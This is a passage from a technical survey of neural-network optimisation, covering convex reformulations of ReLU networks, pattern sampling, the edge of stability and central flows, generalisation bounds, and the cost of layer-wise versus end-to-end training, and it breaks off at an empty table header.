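When a weight vector u has pattern i, the unit's outputs on the training data are DᵢXu, where Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each example that switches the unit on and a 0 for each of the others. These outputs are linear in u. The conditions for u to have pattern i are also linear, since x·u must be at least 0 for each "on" example x and at most 0 for the rest.

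Weight decay deals with the product. Doubling α and halving u leaves the output unchanged and affects only the penalty. The cheapest split makes α and u equal in size, and the unit's penalty is then β times the length of αu. So one can replace each unit by the single vector |α|u, called vᵢ if the output weight is positive and wᵢ if it is negative. The training problem becomes

minimise ½‖Σᵢ DᵢX(vᵢ − wᵢ) − y‖² + β·Σᵢ(‖vᵢ‖ + ‖wᵢ‖)

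subject to (2Dᵢ − I)Xvᵢ ≥ 0 and (2Dᵢ − I)Xwᵢ ≥ 0 for every pattern i.

This problem is convex and belongs to a class called second-order cone programs, which is larger than the class of quadratic programs. It is not a quadratic program because the lengths in the penalty are not squared. The unsquared lengths form a group penalty, which sets a whole vector to exactly zero unless its pattern lowers the loss enough. Solving the problem therefore selects a small number of patterns.

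To recover the network, one turns each non-zero vᵢ into a hidden unit with

u = vᵢ/√‖vᵢ‖ and α = √‖vᵢ‖,

and does the same for each non-zero wᵢ but with α = −√‖wᵢ‖. Let m* be the number of units this produces. Pilanci and Ergen prove that if the network has at least m* hidden units, the convex problem and the original have the same optimal value, and the recovered weights attain it. There is always a solution with m* no greater than n + 1.

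A small example has two training inputs, 1 and −1, both with the label 1, with β = 0.1 and no bias. A unit with positive u is on for the first input only, and a unit with negative u is on for the second only. The solution to the convex problem has a vector of length 0.9 for each of these patterns and an objective of 0.19. The recovered network has hidden weights of about 0.949 and −0.949 and output weights of about 0.949, so it computes 0.9·|x|. A network with one hidden unit can respond to only one of the inputs and has an objective of at least 0.595, which is why the theorem needs a width condition.

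Gradient descent can end at 0.595 even with two hidden units. If all four weights start out positive, both units output zero for the input −1, so that example contributes nothing to the gradient. Pilanci and Ergen saw similar failures with five points on a line. More of their ten runs of stochastic gradient descent reached the optimum as they widened the network from 8 hidden units to 15 and then 50.

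Duality can reveal such failures by giving a lower bound on the objective. For any list z with one number per example, the bound is ½‖y‖² − ½‖y − z‖². It holds if, for every hidden unit with weights of length 1 or less, the inner product of the unit's outputs with z is at most β in absolute value. In the example, z = (0.1, 0.1) meets this condition and gives a bound of 0.19, so a run that ended at 0.595 is at most 0.405 above the optimum. Pilanci and Ergen note that any network trained by backpropagation can be graded this way. On real data, though, checking the condition on z means searching through all the patterns.

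### The cost of an exact solution

The convex problem has 2dP unknowns, where d is the number of inputs, and 2nP inequality constraints. For squared loss, Pilanci and Ergen put the cost with a standard interior-point solver at

O(d³r³(n/r)³ʳ).

With r fixed, this bound is polynomial in the number of examples. In the plane, where r = 2, doubling the data multiplies the bound by 64. But with 1,000 examples and r = 10, the last factor alone is 100³⁰ = 10⁶⁰, and doubling the data multiplies it by about a billion. The data could have as many as 5 × 10²¹ patterns, which is too many to list.

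Pilanci and Ergen point out that r can be small in convolutional networks, where a unit takes input from only a small patch of the image at a time. A 3 × 3 filter has r = 9, but the exponent is still 27 and every patch counts as a training example. The ReLU architecture for which they give this cost also differs from ordinary convolutional networks. *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks* (Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) presents a faster solver, based on ADMM, that reduces the last factor to (n/r)²ʳ per iteration, which is still 10⁴⁰ in the earlier example.

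Pilanci and Ergen acknowledge that no reformulation can in general remove this exponential dependence on d unless P = NP, even for a network with two hidden units. The hardness that Blum and Rivest found in tiny networks therefore remains, now in the length of the list of patterns. This limits premise 2 of the argument for convex layers, because the theory of convex optimisation applies in full to the new problem, but the problem is too large to write down for most datasets.

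### Sampling the patterns

In practice, researchers draw random weight vectors, record the pattern each one produces, and solve the convex problem with only those patterns. Any solution is still a valid network, but the reduced problem covers only part of the original, so its optimum may be higher. In the two-point example, two random draws give the same pattern half the time. When they do, the solver returns 0.595, which is a global optimum of the reduced problem but not of the original. The cause is an unlucky random draw, as it was in the gradient descent run that started with two positive hidden weights.

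How many patterns are enough? Bai and colleagues prove a guarantee with two parameters, ψ and ξ, both between 0 and 1. If the number of sampled patterns is at least the smaller of

(n + 1)/(ψξ) − 1 and (2/ξ)(n + 1 − log ψ),

then with probability at least 1 − ξ, the chance that one further random pattern would lower the optimum is at most ψ. For 1,000 examples and ψ = ξ = 0.1, about 20,000 patterns suffice, whatever the rank of the data.

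Bai and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly bound the gap between the sampled optimum and the true one. They argue that applying it repeatedly allows them to compare the sample with a larger one, and conclude that the trained network is nearly optimal. That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. The chances add up over repeated applications, so with ψ = 0.1 the theorem guarantees nothing after ten more patterns. The theorem also allows a pattern drawn once in a million tries to lower the loss a great deal.

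In experiments, Bai and colleagues reliably got good classifiers using far fewer patterns than examples. But Yin and Lesage-Landry write in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) that the result is sensitive to the choice of patterns and can be much worse than what stochastic gradient descent finds.

Yin and Lesage-Landry's method, designed mainly to make networks robust, starts from a trained network. It fixes the activation pattern and output weight of every hidden unit, then finds the best hidden weights under those restrictions. Since the starting network satisfies them, the solution cannot have a higher objective. An earlier approach also took its patterns from a trained network, but it allowed each pattern both a positive and a negative output weight. This doubled the number of hidden units, so an improvement might have come from the larger network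 rather than from better optimisation. Yin and Lesage-Landry keep the size fixed. Like the layer-wise SVM of Berrada and colleagues, their method is guaranteed to do at least as well on the training objective as the gradient-trained network it starts from, but not to find the best network.

### Deeper networks

With a second ReLU layer, patterns multiply. Each unit in the second layer has its own pattern, which depends on the weights and patterns of the units below it. Ergen and Pilanci (2021), in *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers*, keep this under control by changing the architecture. They place many small networks side by side and add up their outputs. Each sub-network has a first layer of ReLUs that all feed one further ReLU:

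w₃·max{Σⱼ w₂ⱼ·max{x·u₁ⱼ, 0}, 0}.

Training penalises the last two layers of weights and limits the size of the first. Ergen and Pilanci prove that this training problem also has an exact convex equivalent, in which the group penalty selects whole sub-networks. The convex problem needs at most n + 1 sub-networks.

The solution time is polynomial in the number of examples and inputs only if the width of the sub-networks stays fixed. If each first-layer unit has 200 possible patterns, three units have up to 200³ = 8 million combinations. Each combination has eight possible choices of sign for the weights w₂ⱼ, and each sub-network also needs a pattern for its last ReLU. The architecture also differs greatly from a standard deep network, where every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next.

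Ordinary deep networks also have exact convex versions, but these show that convexity alone can mean little. *Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting* (Prakhya and Yurtsever, 2026) studies deep linear networks. For the two-weight network, replacing w1·w2 with a single number p turns the loss into (p − 1)², which is convex. With matrices, a narrow layer limits the rank of the product, and averaging two matrices of rank 1 can give a matrix of rank 2, so the set of allowed products is not convex. Prakhya and Yurtsever rewrite the problem with many more variables, so that the objective is linear and the constraints define a convex set.

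All the non-convexity of the original problem is then in one constraint, which requires a matrix to belong to a "completely positive cone". Optimising over such cones is computationally difficult in general. Prakhya and Yurtsever describe the value of their result as "primarily structural", because a classical method, reduced-rank regression, already solves this training problem directly. *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (2025) gives a similar representation for networks of any depth with ReLUs or other piecewise-polynomial activations, but states that this does not make exact training possible in polynomial time.

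### Stacking convexly trained networks

Bai and colleagues suggest a more practical way to extend convex training to deep networks. An existing layer-wise scheme builds a deep network by joining networks with one hidden layer, and each new layer reduces the training error. Since convex optimisation can train these shallow networks, they propose using it for every layer, so that training the deep network would require no other method. They mention this in a few sentences and do not develop it.

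The reason to expect the error to fall is similar to the Basis Learner's argument about nested sets. Let h be the outputs of the hidden layer just trained, and h·α the network's current prediction. A new layer can reproduce this prediction with two ReLUs, because

max{h·α, 0} − max{−h·α, 0} = h·α.

If the new convex problem includes the patterns of these two units, its optimum cannot be worse than keeping the old prediction. Random sampling will probably miss these patterns, so one would have to add them deliberately. Weight decay also weakens the guarantee, because the two units add 2β‖α‖ to the penalty, so the training loss itself could rise by up to that amount. Even without a penalty, the error may stay the same, as with the Basis Learner.

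Researchers had stacked convexly trained layers before Bai and colleagues made their proposal. *Convexified Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) replaces the training of a convolutional layer with a convex relaxation, which only approximates the original problem, and builds deeper networks one layer at a time. On CIFAR-10, networks with one, two and three layers trained in the ordinary way misclassified 34.1%, 25.0% and 21.5% of test images, and the convexified networks did better at every depth. The first convexified layer needed about 9% more computation per iteration than ordinary training, but the second and third needed only 18% and 7% as much. The paper's theory covers a single hidden layer and the stacking is a heuristic, so there is no proof that each layer lowers the error.

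Tests of stacking with the activation-pattern program have been small. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, adding layers raised test accuracy from 45.9% to 50.1%, but only when combined with column normalisation, a form of rescaling. BoostResNet's greedy training did far better on the same dataset. The experiment suggests that depth can help convexly trained networks, but it gives no reason to expect them to match ordinarily trained ones.

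### Convex deep learning with kernels

A different line of work predates the activation-pattern program. In 2014, Aslan, Zhang and Schuurmans claimed in *Convex Deep Learning via Normalized Kernels* the first fully convex way to train a deep architecture with adaptive hidden layers. Like the method of auxiliary coordinates, their method treats the hidden outputs as unknowns, which leaves two obstacles to convexity. The weights multiply the hidden outputs, and each layer's outputs are both a target for the layer below and an input to the layer above.

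They solve this by describing a layer through relations between examples instead of through its weights. As in the Basis Learner, each hidden unit has a vector of t values, one for each example. The "normalised output kernel" M is the t × t matrix that projects onto the span of these vectors. Its eigenvalues are all 0 or 1, and the number of 1s is the number of linearly independent units. With suitable losses between layers, the training objective is jointly convex in the layers' kernels and the other unknowns.

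The set of projection matrices is not convex, however, because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. Aslan and colleagues therefore allow eigenvalues anywhere between 0 and 1 and fix their sum at the desired number of units. For a layer with one unit, this allows a matrix with two eigenvalues of ½, which no single unit can produce. The solution may therefore not correspond to any network of the intended width, whereas Pilanci and Ergen's program always yields usable weights. The matrices are also large. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, each would have 3.6 billion entries. Aslan and colleagues acknowledged that their method did not yet scale like existing deep learning methods.

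The reviews published by NIPS (now NeurIPS) were divided. One reviewer recommended "a clear accept". Another called the method "more of an academic curiosity", partly because it needs the test inputs during training. This reviewer also objected that local minima, the problem convex training is meant to avoid, did not seem to be serious in real networks.

Aslan and colleagues replied with an experiment on small subsets of five datasets. They trained a three-layer version of their model by local optimisation, without the convex relaxation, and reported that the convex version had a lower test error on all five. The local version misclassified 12.7% of MNIST digits and 7.3% of letters, while an SVM with no hidden layer misclassified 12.3% and 4.8%. They concluded that local minima can be a problem for this architecture and these datasets. But the relaxation changes the model as well as the optimisation,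 so bad local minima may not explain the whole gap. The result is also weak evidence about the networks the reviewer had in mind, which were larger and had a different architecture.

Later theory gives the objection some support for wide networks. Bai and colleagues cite a result that a ReLU network with one hidden layer has no "spurious valleys" if it has at least 2n + 2 hidden units. This means that from any starting point, some path leads to a global optimum without the loss ever rising. Pilanci and Ergen's theorem may itself require as many as n + 1 hidden units, about half that number. Gradient descent might still fail to follow the path, and Bai and colleagues list no general guarantee that it converges. The reviewer's point therefore counts more against the practical benefit of convex training than against its value as a source of proofs.

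### How far convex training has scaled

Pilanci and Ergen's largest test of a ReLU network used 106 images from two CIFAR-10 classes and 12 hidden units. Sampling soon made much larger problems possible. *Demystifying Batch Normalization in ReLU Networks* (2021) trained a two-layer convolutional network on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and reached a test accuracy of 66.9%. It still used a form of gradient descent, AdamW, but on a convex objective. *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks* (2023) used 4,096 patterns on full-size CIFAR-10 images and reports a lower objective and better test accuracy than stochastic gradient descent on the non-convex problem.

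In *Scaling Convex Neural Networks with Burer-Monteiro Factorization*, Sahiner, Ergen and colleagues (2024) found that for several two-layer architectures, the penalty in the convex problem becomes impractical to compute at moderate scales. To avoid this, they write the unknown matrix as a product of smaller ones. This makes the problem non-convex again, but they bound how far a solution is from the optimum.

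The same year, in *CRONOS*, Feng, Frangella and Pilanci (2024) introduced a solver they call the first to scale convex training to datasets such as ImageNet. They write that earlier work was restricted to downsampled versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the 2023 experiments used full-size CIFAR-10. They prove convergence to a global minimum only for two-layer networks. For deeper networks, they combine the solver with alternating minimisation, a form of block coordinate descent.

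*A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) reports that assuming most weights are zero leaves few enough patterns for exact convex training on large datasets, without sampling. With 1,000 examples and 10 inputs, for instance, a unit that reads only two inputs has at most 2,000 patterns for each of the 45 possible pairs, or 90,000 in all.

*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) uses convex training with language models, the largest models involved so far. Its method, COALA, learns from pairs of answers where people preferred one over the other. COALA freezes the language model and trains a two-layer network on its internal features to predict which answer people prefer, whereas direct preference optimisation (DPO), the standard method the paper compares it with, adjusts the language model itself. COALA first solves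 the convex problem with sampled patterns, then freezes the hidden layer and refits the output weights by logistic regression, which is also convex.

Feng and Pilanci tested six models, including Llama-3.1-8B, on four datasets. They report competitive results with as little as 17.6% of DPO's computation, and a single consumer graphics card was enough for the Llama model. Convex training did not set any of Llama's eight billion weights, and they state that the guarantee of global optimality covers only the added network. They also state that COALA scores preferences between answers rather than changing the probabilities with which the language model produces text.

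## What a guarantee of decreasing error promises

Most of the methods described so far come with a proof about how training lowers the error, but these proofs differ greatly in strength. The table lists the main kinds from weakest to strongest.

| Guarantee | Example | What it leaves open | Which error it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objective never rises | Basis Learner, layer-wise SVM | It may stay high | Training error, sometimes with a penalty added |
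| Training converges to a stationary point | Zhang and Brand's block method | The point may be a saddle or a poor local minimum | Neither |
| The error falls at a stated rate under a condition | BoostResNet | The condition may fail | Training error |
| Training reaches the global optimum of the regularised objective | Pilanci and Ergen's convex program | Even the best value may be high | Training error plus a penalty on the weights |

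The ranking is rough because a stronger guarantee does not always include the weaker ones. Training can converge to a stationary point even if the loss sometimes rises. BoostResNet's bound limits the error after T blocks, but an individual block may still raise it. Convergence to a stationary point does not bound the error, because it limits the slope of the objective rather than its value. Minimising a regularised objective usually does not give the lowest possible training error. In the two-point example for the convex program, the optimal network outputs 0.9 where the label is 1, because a larger output would increase the weight-decay penalty by more than it would reduce the error. None of the four guarantees limits the test error.

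### Refitting the output layer

The weakest guarantee, that training error never rises as units are added, is easy to meet. A method only has to keep the old units and refit the output layer exactly, as the Basis Learner does, because the solver can always give the new units zero weight. Livni and colleagues write that the training error is "guaranteed to decrease at every iteration", but their proof shows only that it cannot rise.

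The argument holds however the new units are chosen. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, and each new unit is a list of 1,000 random numbers, one per example, drawn without looking at the inputs or the labels. Refitting the output by least squares after each addition never raises the squared training error. On average, k units remove k/1,000 of the initial error, so 500 units halve it and 1,000 bring it to zero. The resulting model is useless for prediction because a new example has no random numbers assigned to it.

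The guarantee requires that the old units stay and that the solver do at least as well as the previous weights. With a penalty on the output weights, the guarantee applies to the sum of loss and penalty, since unused units add nothing to either. A method that replaces the old units needs another argument that the new ones can reproduce the earlier prediction.

A loss that never rises and cannot go below zero must converge, but not necessarily to a value near its minimum. For example, a loss of 0.5 + 0.5ᵗ after step t falls at every step but never gets below 0.5. Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026) prove in *Training Under Challenge* that a network's weights can converge to a point that is not globally optimal even when training reaches the exact optimum of the output layer infinitely often. This happens in a ReLU network they construct, because refitting the output layer leaves one direction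 in the hidden features unexplored.

One proposed test of a trained network is to construct complete alternatives with the same architecture. If the network's loss is 0.5 and an alternative achieves 0.3, the network's loss is at least 0.2 above the optimum. Failing to find a better alternative is evidence of a global optimum only if one can also show that the search covers the ways the network could improve. In a test on an 18-layer residual network with a known optimum, eight types of alternative provided this coverage. The resulting upper bounds on the distance from the optimum were between 1.74 and 3.02 times the true distance.

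### Safe steps for end-to-end training

Adjusting all the weights together can also come with a guarantee that the loss never rises. Call a loss f "L-smooth" if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. Such a loss lies on or below a quadratic bowl that touches it at the current weights x:

f(x + d) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·d + (L/2)‖d‖².

Setting d = −η∇f(x), which is a gradient step of size η, gives the descent lemma:

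f(x − η∇f(x)) ≤ f(x) − η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇f(x)‖².

The loss therefore falls whenever η is below 2/L and the gradient is not zero, even if f is not convex. With η = 1/L, each step lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L). Since a non-negative loss can only fall by a limited amount in total, the gradients must shrink towards zero. The lemma therefore also gives the stationary-point guarantee.

In the two-weight network, a step of size 0.1 from (0.5, 0.5) stays in a region where L = 1.5 is large enough, so the lemma guarantees a loss of at most 0.458 after the step. The actual loss is 0.448. But no single L works for all weights, because the curvature in the direction of w1 is 2·w2², which has no upper limit. Streeter (2023) notes in *Universal Majorization-Minimization Algorithms* that the losses used to train neural networks are in general neither convex nor smooth in this sense.

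Majorisation-minimisation methods avoid the need for a single L by computing and minimising a new upper bound, called a majoriser, at every step. The layer-wise SVM works in the same way. Streeter's algorithm, SafeRate, does this for the step size alone:

1. Choose a direction, such as the negative gradient, and a maximum step size.
2. Compute a polynomial that is at least as high as the loss for every step size up to the maximum. A program derives it automatically by tracking ranges of possible values through each operation in the network.
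3. Take the step size that minimises the polynomial.
4. Double the maximum if the chosen step was at least half of it. Otherwise halve it.

One can do the calculation by hand for the two-weight network at (0.5, 0.5). After a gradient step of size η, the loss is ((0.5 + 0.75η)² − 1)². For η up to 1, its second derivative is at most 8.3, so the loss is at most

0.5625 − 1.125η + 4.15η².

This bound is smallest at η = 0.136, and that step lowers the loss to 0.407. If the maximum is 0.5 instead, the second derivative is at most 2.92, so the bound is tighter and allows a step of 0.386, which lowers the loss to 0.142. A smaller maximum can therefore lead to a longer step.

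Streeter proves that SafeRate, which needs one additional forward pass per step, never raises the loss. He found the bounds tight in practice for networks with up to 64 hidden layers. But there is no complete theory of how tight they are, so his theorem about convergence speed still assumes a smooth loss.

Bernstein, Mingard and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Gradient Descent*, derive a bound from the network's architecture, so the user has no learning rate to set. Their method trained a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet to a test accuracy of 65.5%. To derive the bound, they assume that the part of each output change that a linear approximation misses, multiplied by the slope of the loss, averages to zero over the examples. In the two-weight network, this average is about 0.039 for a step of size 0.1 from (0.5, −0.5). Bernstein and colleagues report that the assumption did not noticeably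 weaken the algorithm in practice, but the error is guaranteed to decrease only when the assumption holds.

A proof that the loss never rises is therefore not an advantage peculiar to layer-wise training.

### The edge of stability

Ordinary training makes progress without this guarantee, and requiring it can take a lot of computation. On the parabola ½Sx², a gradient step of size η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. With η = 0.1, a curvature of 19 gives a factor of −0.9, so x changes sign at every step but shrinks. A curvature of 21 gives −1.1, so x grows in magnitude without limit. The threshold is S = 2/η. For a network, the quantity corresponding to S is the "sharpness", the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction.

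Cohen, Kaur and colleagues measured the sharpness while training many kinds of network on all the examples at once (*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, 2021). The sharpness tended to rise until it reached 2/η, then hovered at or just above that value. The loss then went up and down from step to step but still fell over longer periods. The descent lemma does not apply here because it requires a sharpness below 2/η.

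A smaller step size can keep the sharpness below the threshold, but training then takes far more iterations. When the team trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 by following the gradient in extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the threshold throughout would require a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 iterations, compared with 329 iterations at a step size of 0.16. The team also tried setting each step size to 1 divided by the current sharpness, which made the loss fall at every step. A fixed step size based on the initial sharpness did much better, even though it often raised the loss.

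The 2/η rule is precise only when each step uses the whole training set. With random batches, the sharpness doesn't always settle at a particular value, though larger steps still lead to less sharp regions.

### Central flows

Why doesn't training diverge once the sharpness passes the threshold? Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, build on earlier work showing that the oscillations themselves reduce the sharpness. A two-variable loss from Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, makes this visible:

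½(y + x)x² − ε(x + y), with ε small.

This loss has a valley along x = 0, and the sharpness at each point of the valley floor is y. The gradient with respect to y is x²/2 − ε, so each step increases y while x is close to zero. With a step size of 0.3, x starts to oscillate once y passes about 6.67. When x² exceeds 2ε, the gradient changes sign and y falls again. If ε = 0.01, the increases and decreases in y balance when x² averages 0.02.

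The central flow describes the path that remains after averaging out such oscillations. With a single oscillating direction, it is

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)].

Here w is the vector of all the weights, L is the loss, S is the sharpness, and σ² is the average squared size of the oscillations. The last term pushes the weights towards less sharp regions. While the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the flow follows the negative gradient. When the sharpness reaches 2/η, σ² takes the value that stops it from rising further. The central flow is therefore gradient descent in continuous time, restricted to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η.

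Cohen, Damian and colleagues prove that the loss never rises along the central flow. The weakest kind of guarantee therefore holds for this smoothed path, even though the actual steps violate it. The actual loss is on average higher than the loss along the flow, by σ²/η when one direction oscillates, because the weights bounce from side to side in a valley while the flow follows its floor.

The evidence that real training follows this path comes from experiments. The flow was derived by informal reasoning, but it closely predicted the weights and the averaged loss over long runs on several architectures. It is less accurate with very large learning rates or after large spikes in the loss, and errors are more common with cross-entropy than with squared loss. The analysis covers only training on the full dataset.

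Berthier's paper studies a setting where the central flow is the limit of gradient descent. The loss is the sum of a valley and a perturbation of size ε, and the limit is reached as ε shrinks to zero. Oscillations happen from one step to the next, the cycles that regulate the sharpness take on the order of 1/√ε steps, and movement along the valley takes on the order of 1/ε steps. For ε = 0.0001, the last two are roughly 100 and 10,000 steps. Berthier describes the results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence, because the method does not bound the error of the approximation. He also notes artificial cases in which the prediction fails.

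Two other papers model the oscillations in more detail. *Edge Flow* (2026) uses a separate equation for the size of the oscillations, so that their size lags behind changes in the sharpness. The model therefore reproduces how sharpness overshoots 2/η and then settles, whereas the central flow holds it exactly at 2/η. *Rod Flow* (2026) reports tracking gradient descent precisely on a two-variable loss where the central flow takes a different path. These models make ordinary training easier to predict without making any subproblem convex, but they don't guarantee that a given run will reach a low loss.

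### From training error to test error

All of these results concern the training data, and a low training error doesn't guarantee a low error on new data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of the training images with random ones. Standard networks still learned to fit the random labels perfectly, with the same settings for stochastic gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the error on new images approached 90%, the error rate of guessing, as the share of random labels approached 100%.

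A stronger optimisation guarantee would not have changed this outcome, because a proof of optimality holds whatever the labels are. The Basis Learner also fits any labelling once its units span all the training examples. The idealised algorithm selects its hidden units without using the labels, so running it to completion on correct labels and on random ones would produce the same hidden layers, with only the output weights differing.

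*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment is a problem for classical learning theory. If a learner can choose only from a simple class of functions, its training and test errors should be close. On random labels the test error must be high, so the training error should be high too. Instead it is almost zero, so the class is not simple. Yet the same networks do well on new images when the labels are correct.

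A bound on test error therefore needs assumptions that the optimisation theorems do not make. Researchers usually assume that the training examples and future cases are independent draws from the same source. They must also limit the learner's ability to fit arbitrary labels, or assume something about how the true labels depend on the inputs.

The classical way to limit the learner uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. For networks of width γ and depth Δ with d inputs, Livni and colleagues derive an upper bound on the VC dimension that grows in proportion to

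γ²(d + Δ)².

Their best network for recognising convex shapes had width 150 and depth 3, and each image had 784 pixels. Without the constant factor, the formula gives about 14 billion, far more than the 8,000 training images, so the bound guarantees nothing about the test error. Livni and colleagues call it "rather coarse" and suspect that it can be improved substantially. They use it mainly as a reason to connect each hidden unit to only two others.

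The test-error bounds for BoostResNet, RFRBoost and Akiyama's method, like Daniely's theorem, depend on assumptions about the network's complexity, its features or the data. Convex subproblems alone would not guarantee performance on new data.

Testing on held-out data gives a much tighter bound. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 50,000 independent test images we can be 95% confident that the true error is at most 0.55 percentage points above the measured one. The Basis Learner misclassified 15.45% of the test images of convex shapes, so its error on further images from the same source is probably no more than about 16%. This calculation requires that nobody used the test images to train or choose the network. It also applies to a network trained end to end.

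## What is lost when layers are trained separately

A greedy method chooses each layer by how much it lowers the error at that stage, which can make it a poor foundation for the layers above. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, argue that this is the fundamental reason layer-wise training usually does worse than end-to-end training. When all the layers train together, the upper layers learn the complicated parts of the task, and the lower layers no longer have to approximate those parts badly. The lower layers' features then improve, which Allen-Zhu and Li call backward feature correction.

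### An input in the wrong place

Their example is a function of three inputs:

x1⁴ + 2x2⁴ + 0.1·(x1⁴ + 2x2⁴ + x3²)².

The network that has to learn the target function consists of units that square a weighted sum. It starts with the squares of the inputs, so its first trainable stage can produce polynomials of degree four and its second polynomials of degree eight. The efficient solution is for the first stage to learn x1⁴ + 2x2⁴. The second stage then adds x3² to this feature, squares the sum and multiplies the result by 0.1. Each stage then has to learn only a quadratic function of the features it receives.

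Now suppose that the first stage trains alone. It will fit the whole target as closely as a polynomial of degree four can, including the part that belongs to the second stage. Multiplying out the last term of the target gives 0.1·x3⁴, which the first stage can produce exactly, and 0.2·x1⁴x3², which it cannot. The closest substitute for the latter includes some multiple of x1²x3². According to Allen-Zhu and Li, the best fit could therefore be

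(x1² + √0.1·x3²)² + 2x2⁴.

When x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the feature should equal 1 for any x3, but the contaminated version equals 1.73 when x3 = 1 and 5.13 when x3 = 2. If the first stage is frozen at this point, the second stage cannot produce the target's x1⁸ term without also producing an x3⁸ term, which the target does not contain.

Joint training can remove the contamination. As the second stage learns to approximate the last term, less of that term remains for the first stage to fit, and gradient descent reduces the share of x3 in the first stage's features. Cleaner features improve the second stage in turn. Allen-Zhu and Li use another example to show how fast this can work:

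x1⁴ + x2⁴ + α·[(x1⁴ + x3)² + (x2⁴ + x4)²], with α small.

A first stage trained alone may learn features that are off by about α. The second stage's output is multiplied by α, so the error carried into that output is only about α². When both stages train together, the first stage has to absorb only this smaller error, so its feature error also falls to about α². With α = 0.1, the feature error would fall from about 0.1 to 0.01, then to 0.001, and so on. In practice these improvements happen simultaneously, not in separate rounds.

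A better solver would not help a greedy method here, because the contaminated features are the optimal solution to the first stage's subproblem. A solver that guaranteed global optimality would return these features and prove them optimal. A method that revisits its layers, such as block coordinate descent, could correct them later.

The same example contains a different trap, because

x1⁴ + x2⁴ = (x1² + 2x2²)²/5 + (2x1² − x2²)²/5.

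A first stage with two units could learn the two squares on the right instead of x1⁴ and x2⁴. Its output would be the same, but no quadratic function of those squares, x3 and x4 gives the rest of the target. The subproblem has several optimal solutions, and only some are useful to the next layer. Allen-Zhu and Li avoid this problem by giving each layer many more units than it needs, with random starting weights. The layer then learns squares varied enough for the next layer to build what it needs.

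### What Allen-Zhu and Li prove

Their main theorem covers networks with the activation function z². The target function is also such a network, with L layers and a polynomial degree of 2ᴸ. Its output is a weighted sum over its layers, with weights α₂, …, α_L. With probability at least 0.99, a variant of stochastic gradient descent finds a network F whose expected squared error on new data is at most ε². For d inputs, the number of examples and the running time grow only polynomially in d/ε.

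Unlike most of the guarantees for layer-wise methods, this one limits the test error, but it needs strong assumptions about the data and the target:

- The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or one of certain mixtures of Gaussians.
- The target's layers become narrower with depth, and some connections skip layers.
- Each layer contributes much less to the output than the one below it. Allen-Zhu and Li call this the "information gap".
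- The depth L grows more slowly than log log d.

The last condition is severe, since taking the natural logarithm of a million twice gives only about 2.6. Allen-Zhu and Li say the result covers very deep networks, which is true only in the limit of enormous inputs.

A companion theorem quantifies backward feature correction. Once the first ℓ layers have low error, the error in the features of a lower layer j is at most about α_{ℓ+1}/α_j, plus a term for the remaining regression error. Suppose that layers 2, 3 and 4 have weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. While layer 2 is the highest layer in training, its features may be off by about 0.1. Once layer 3 is training too, they may be off by only about 0.01. The theorem applies to networks along the path of gradient descent. Other networks with equally low error may have quite different features.

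For the proof, the algorithm adds the layers one at a time from the bottom, much as a greedy method does, but it never freezes a layer. A network built in stages can therefore learn at least these targets efficiently, as long as the early layers can still change.

Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that several simpler methods fail on targets of this kind. A linear model on fixed features needs more than

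C(d, 2ᴸ⁻¹)/1000

features to get even a moderately low error on 99% of the targets in a certain class. Here C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b things from a. Kernel methods, including those based on the neural tangent kernel, need more than that number of training examples. When L grows with d, the number increases faster than any polynomial in d. Networks with one hidden layer and polynomial activations have a similar limit on their width. Least squares on fixed features is convex, so these results show what convexity can cost when the features cannot adapt.

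They prove no such result for layer-wise training. They write that it misses the correction step and is therefore unlikely to recover the target accurately, and that they do not believe it can do so in polynomial time. The worked examples make this plausible, but a proof would have to rule out every greedy method, with any width and any objective for each layer. The Basis Learner, for example, never revises a unit and can still fit any training data, though it may need as many units as there are examples. The argument is also consistent with the proofs by Daniely and by Ren and colleagues that layer-wise training can succeed, because those proofs assume that the intermediate layers receive clean signals. In the example with x3, the first stage has no clean signal.

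### The cost of freezing

To look for the effect in real networks, Allen-Zhu and Li first trained only the bottom layer of AlexNet, an image network from 2012 with five convolutional layers. After 80 epochs, its features had stopped improving. They then trained all five layers for another 120 epochs, and pictures of the bottom layer's features show further improvement.

A more systematic test used VGG networks with 13 and 19 layers and wide ResNets with 22 and 34 layers. In each phase, the team added one convolutional layer, or one block of two in the ResNets, and put a temporary linear classifier on top. They trained the new layer or block and the classifier for 120 epochs, then froze the former and discarded the classifier. The comparison runs grew the network the same way but kept training all the earlier layers, so the difference in accuracy is the accuracy lost by freezing.

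Layer-wise training was already behind joint training at the second hidden layer, even though Allen-Zhu and Li had chosen architectures to suit layer-wise training. In moderately wide networks, such as those of width 64, its test accuracy stopped improving after the third layer.

They also measured how far down in the network the correction has to reach. They trained the lower part of a 34-layer wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, froze some or all of it, and then trained the remaining layers. The table gives the test accuracy of single networks in per cent.

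| | Lowest 3 layers first | Lowest 11 layers first | Lowest 21 layers first |
|---|---|---|---|
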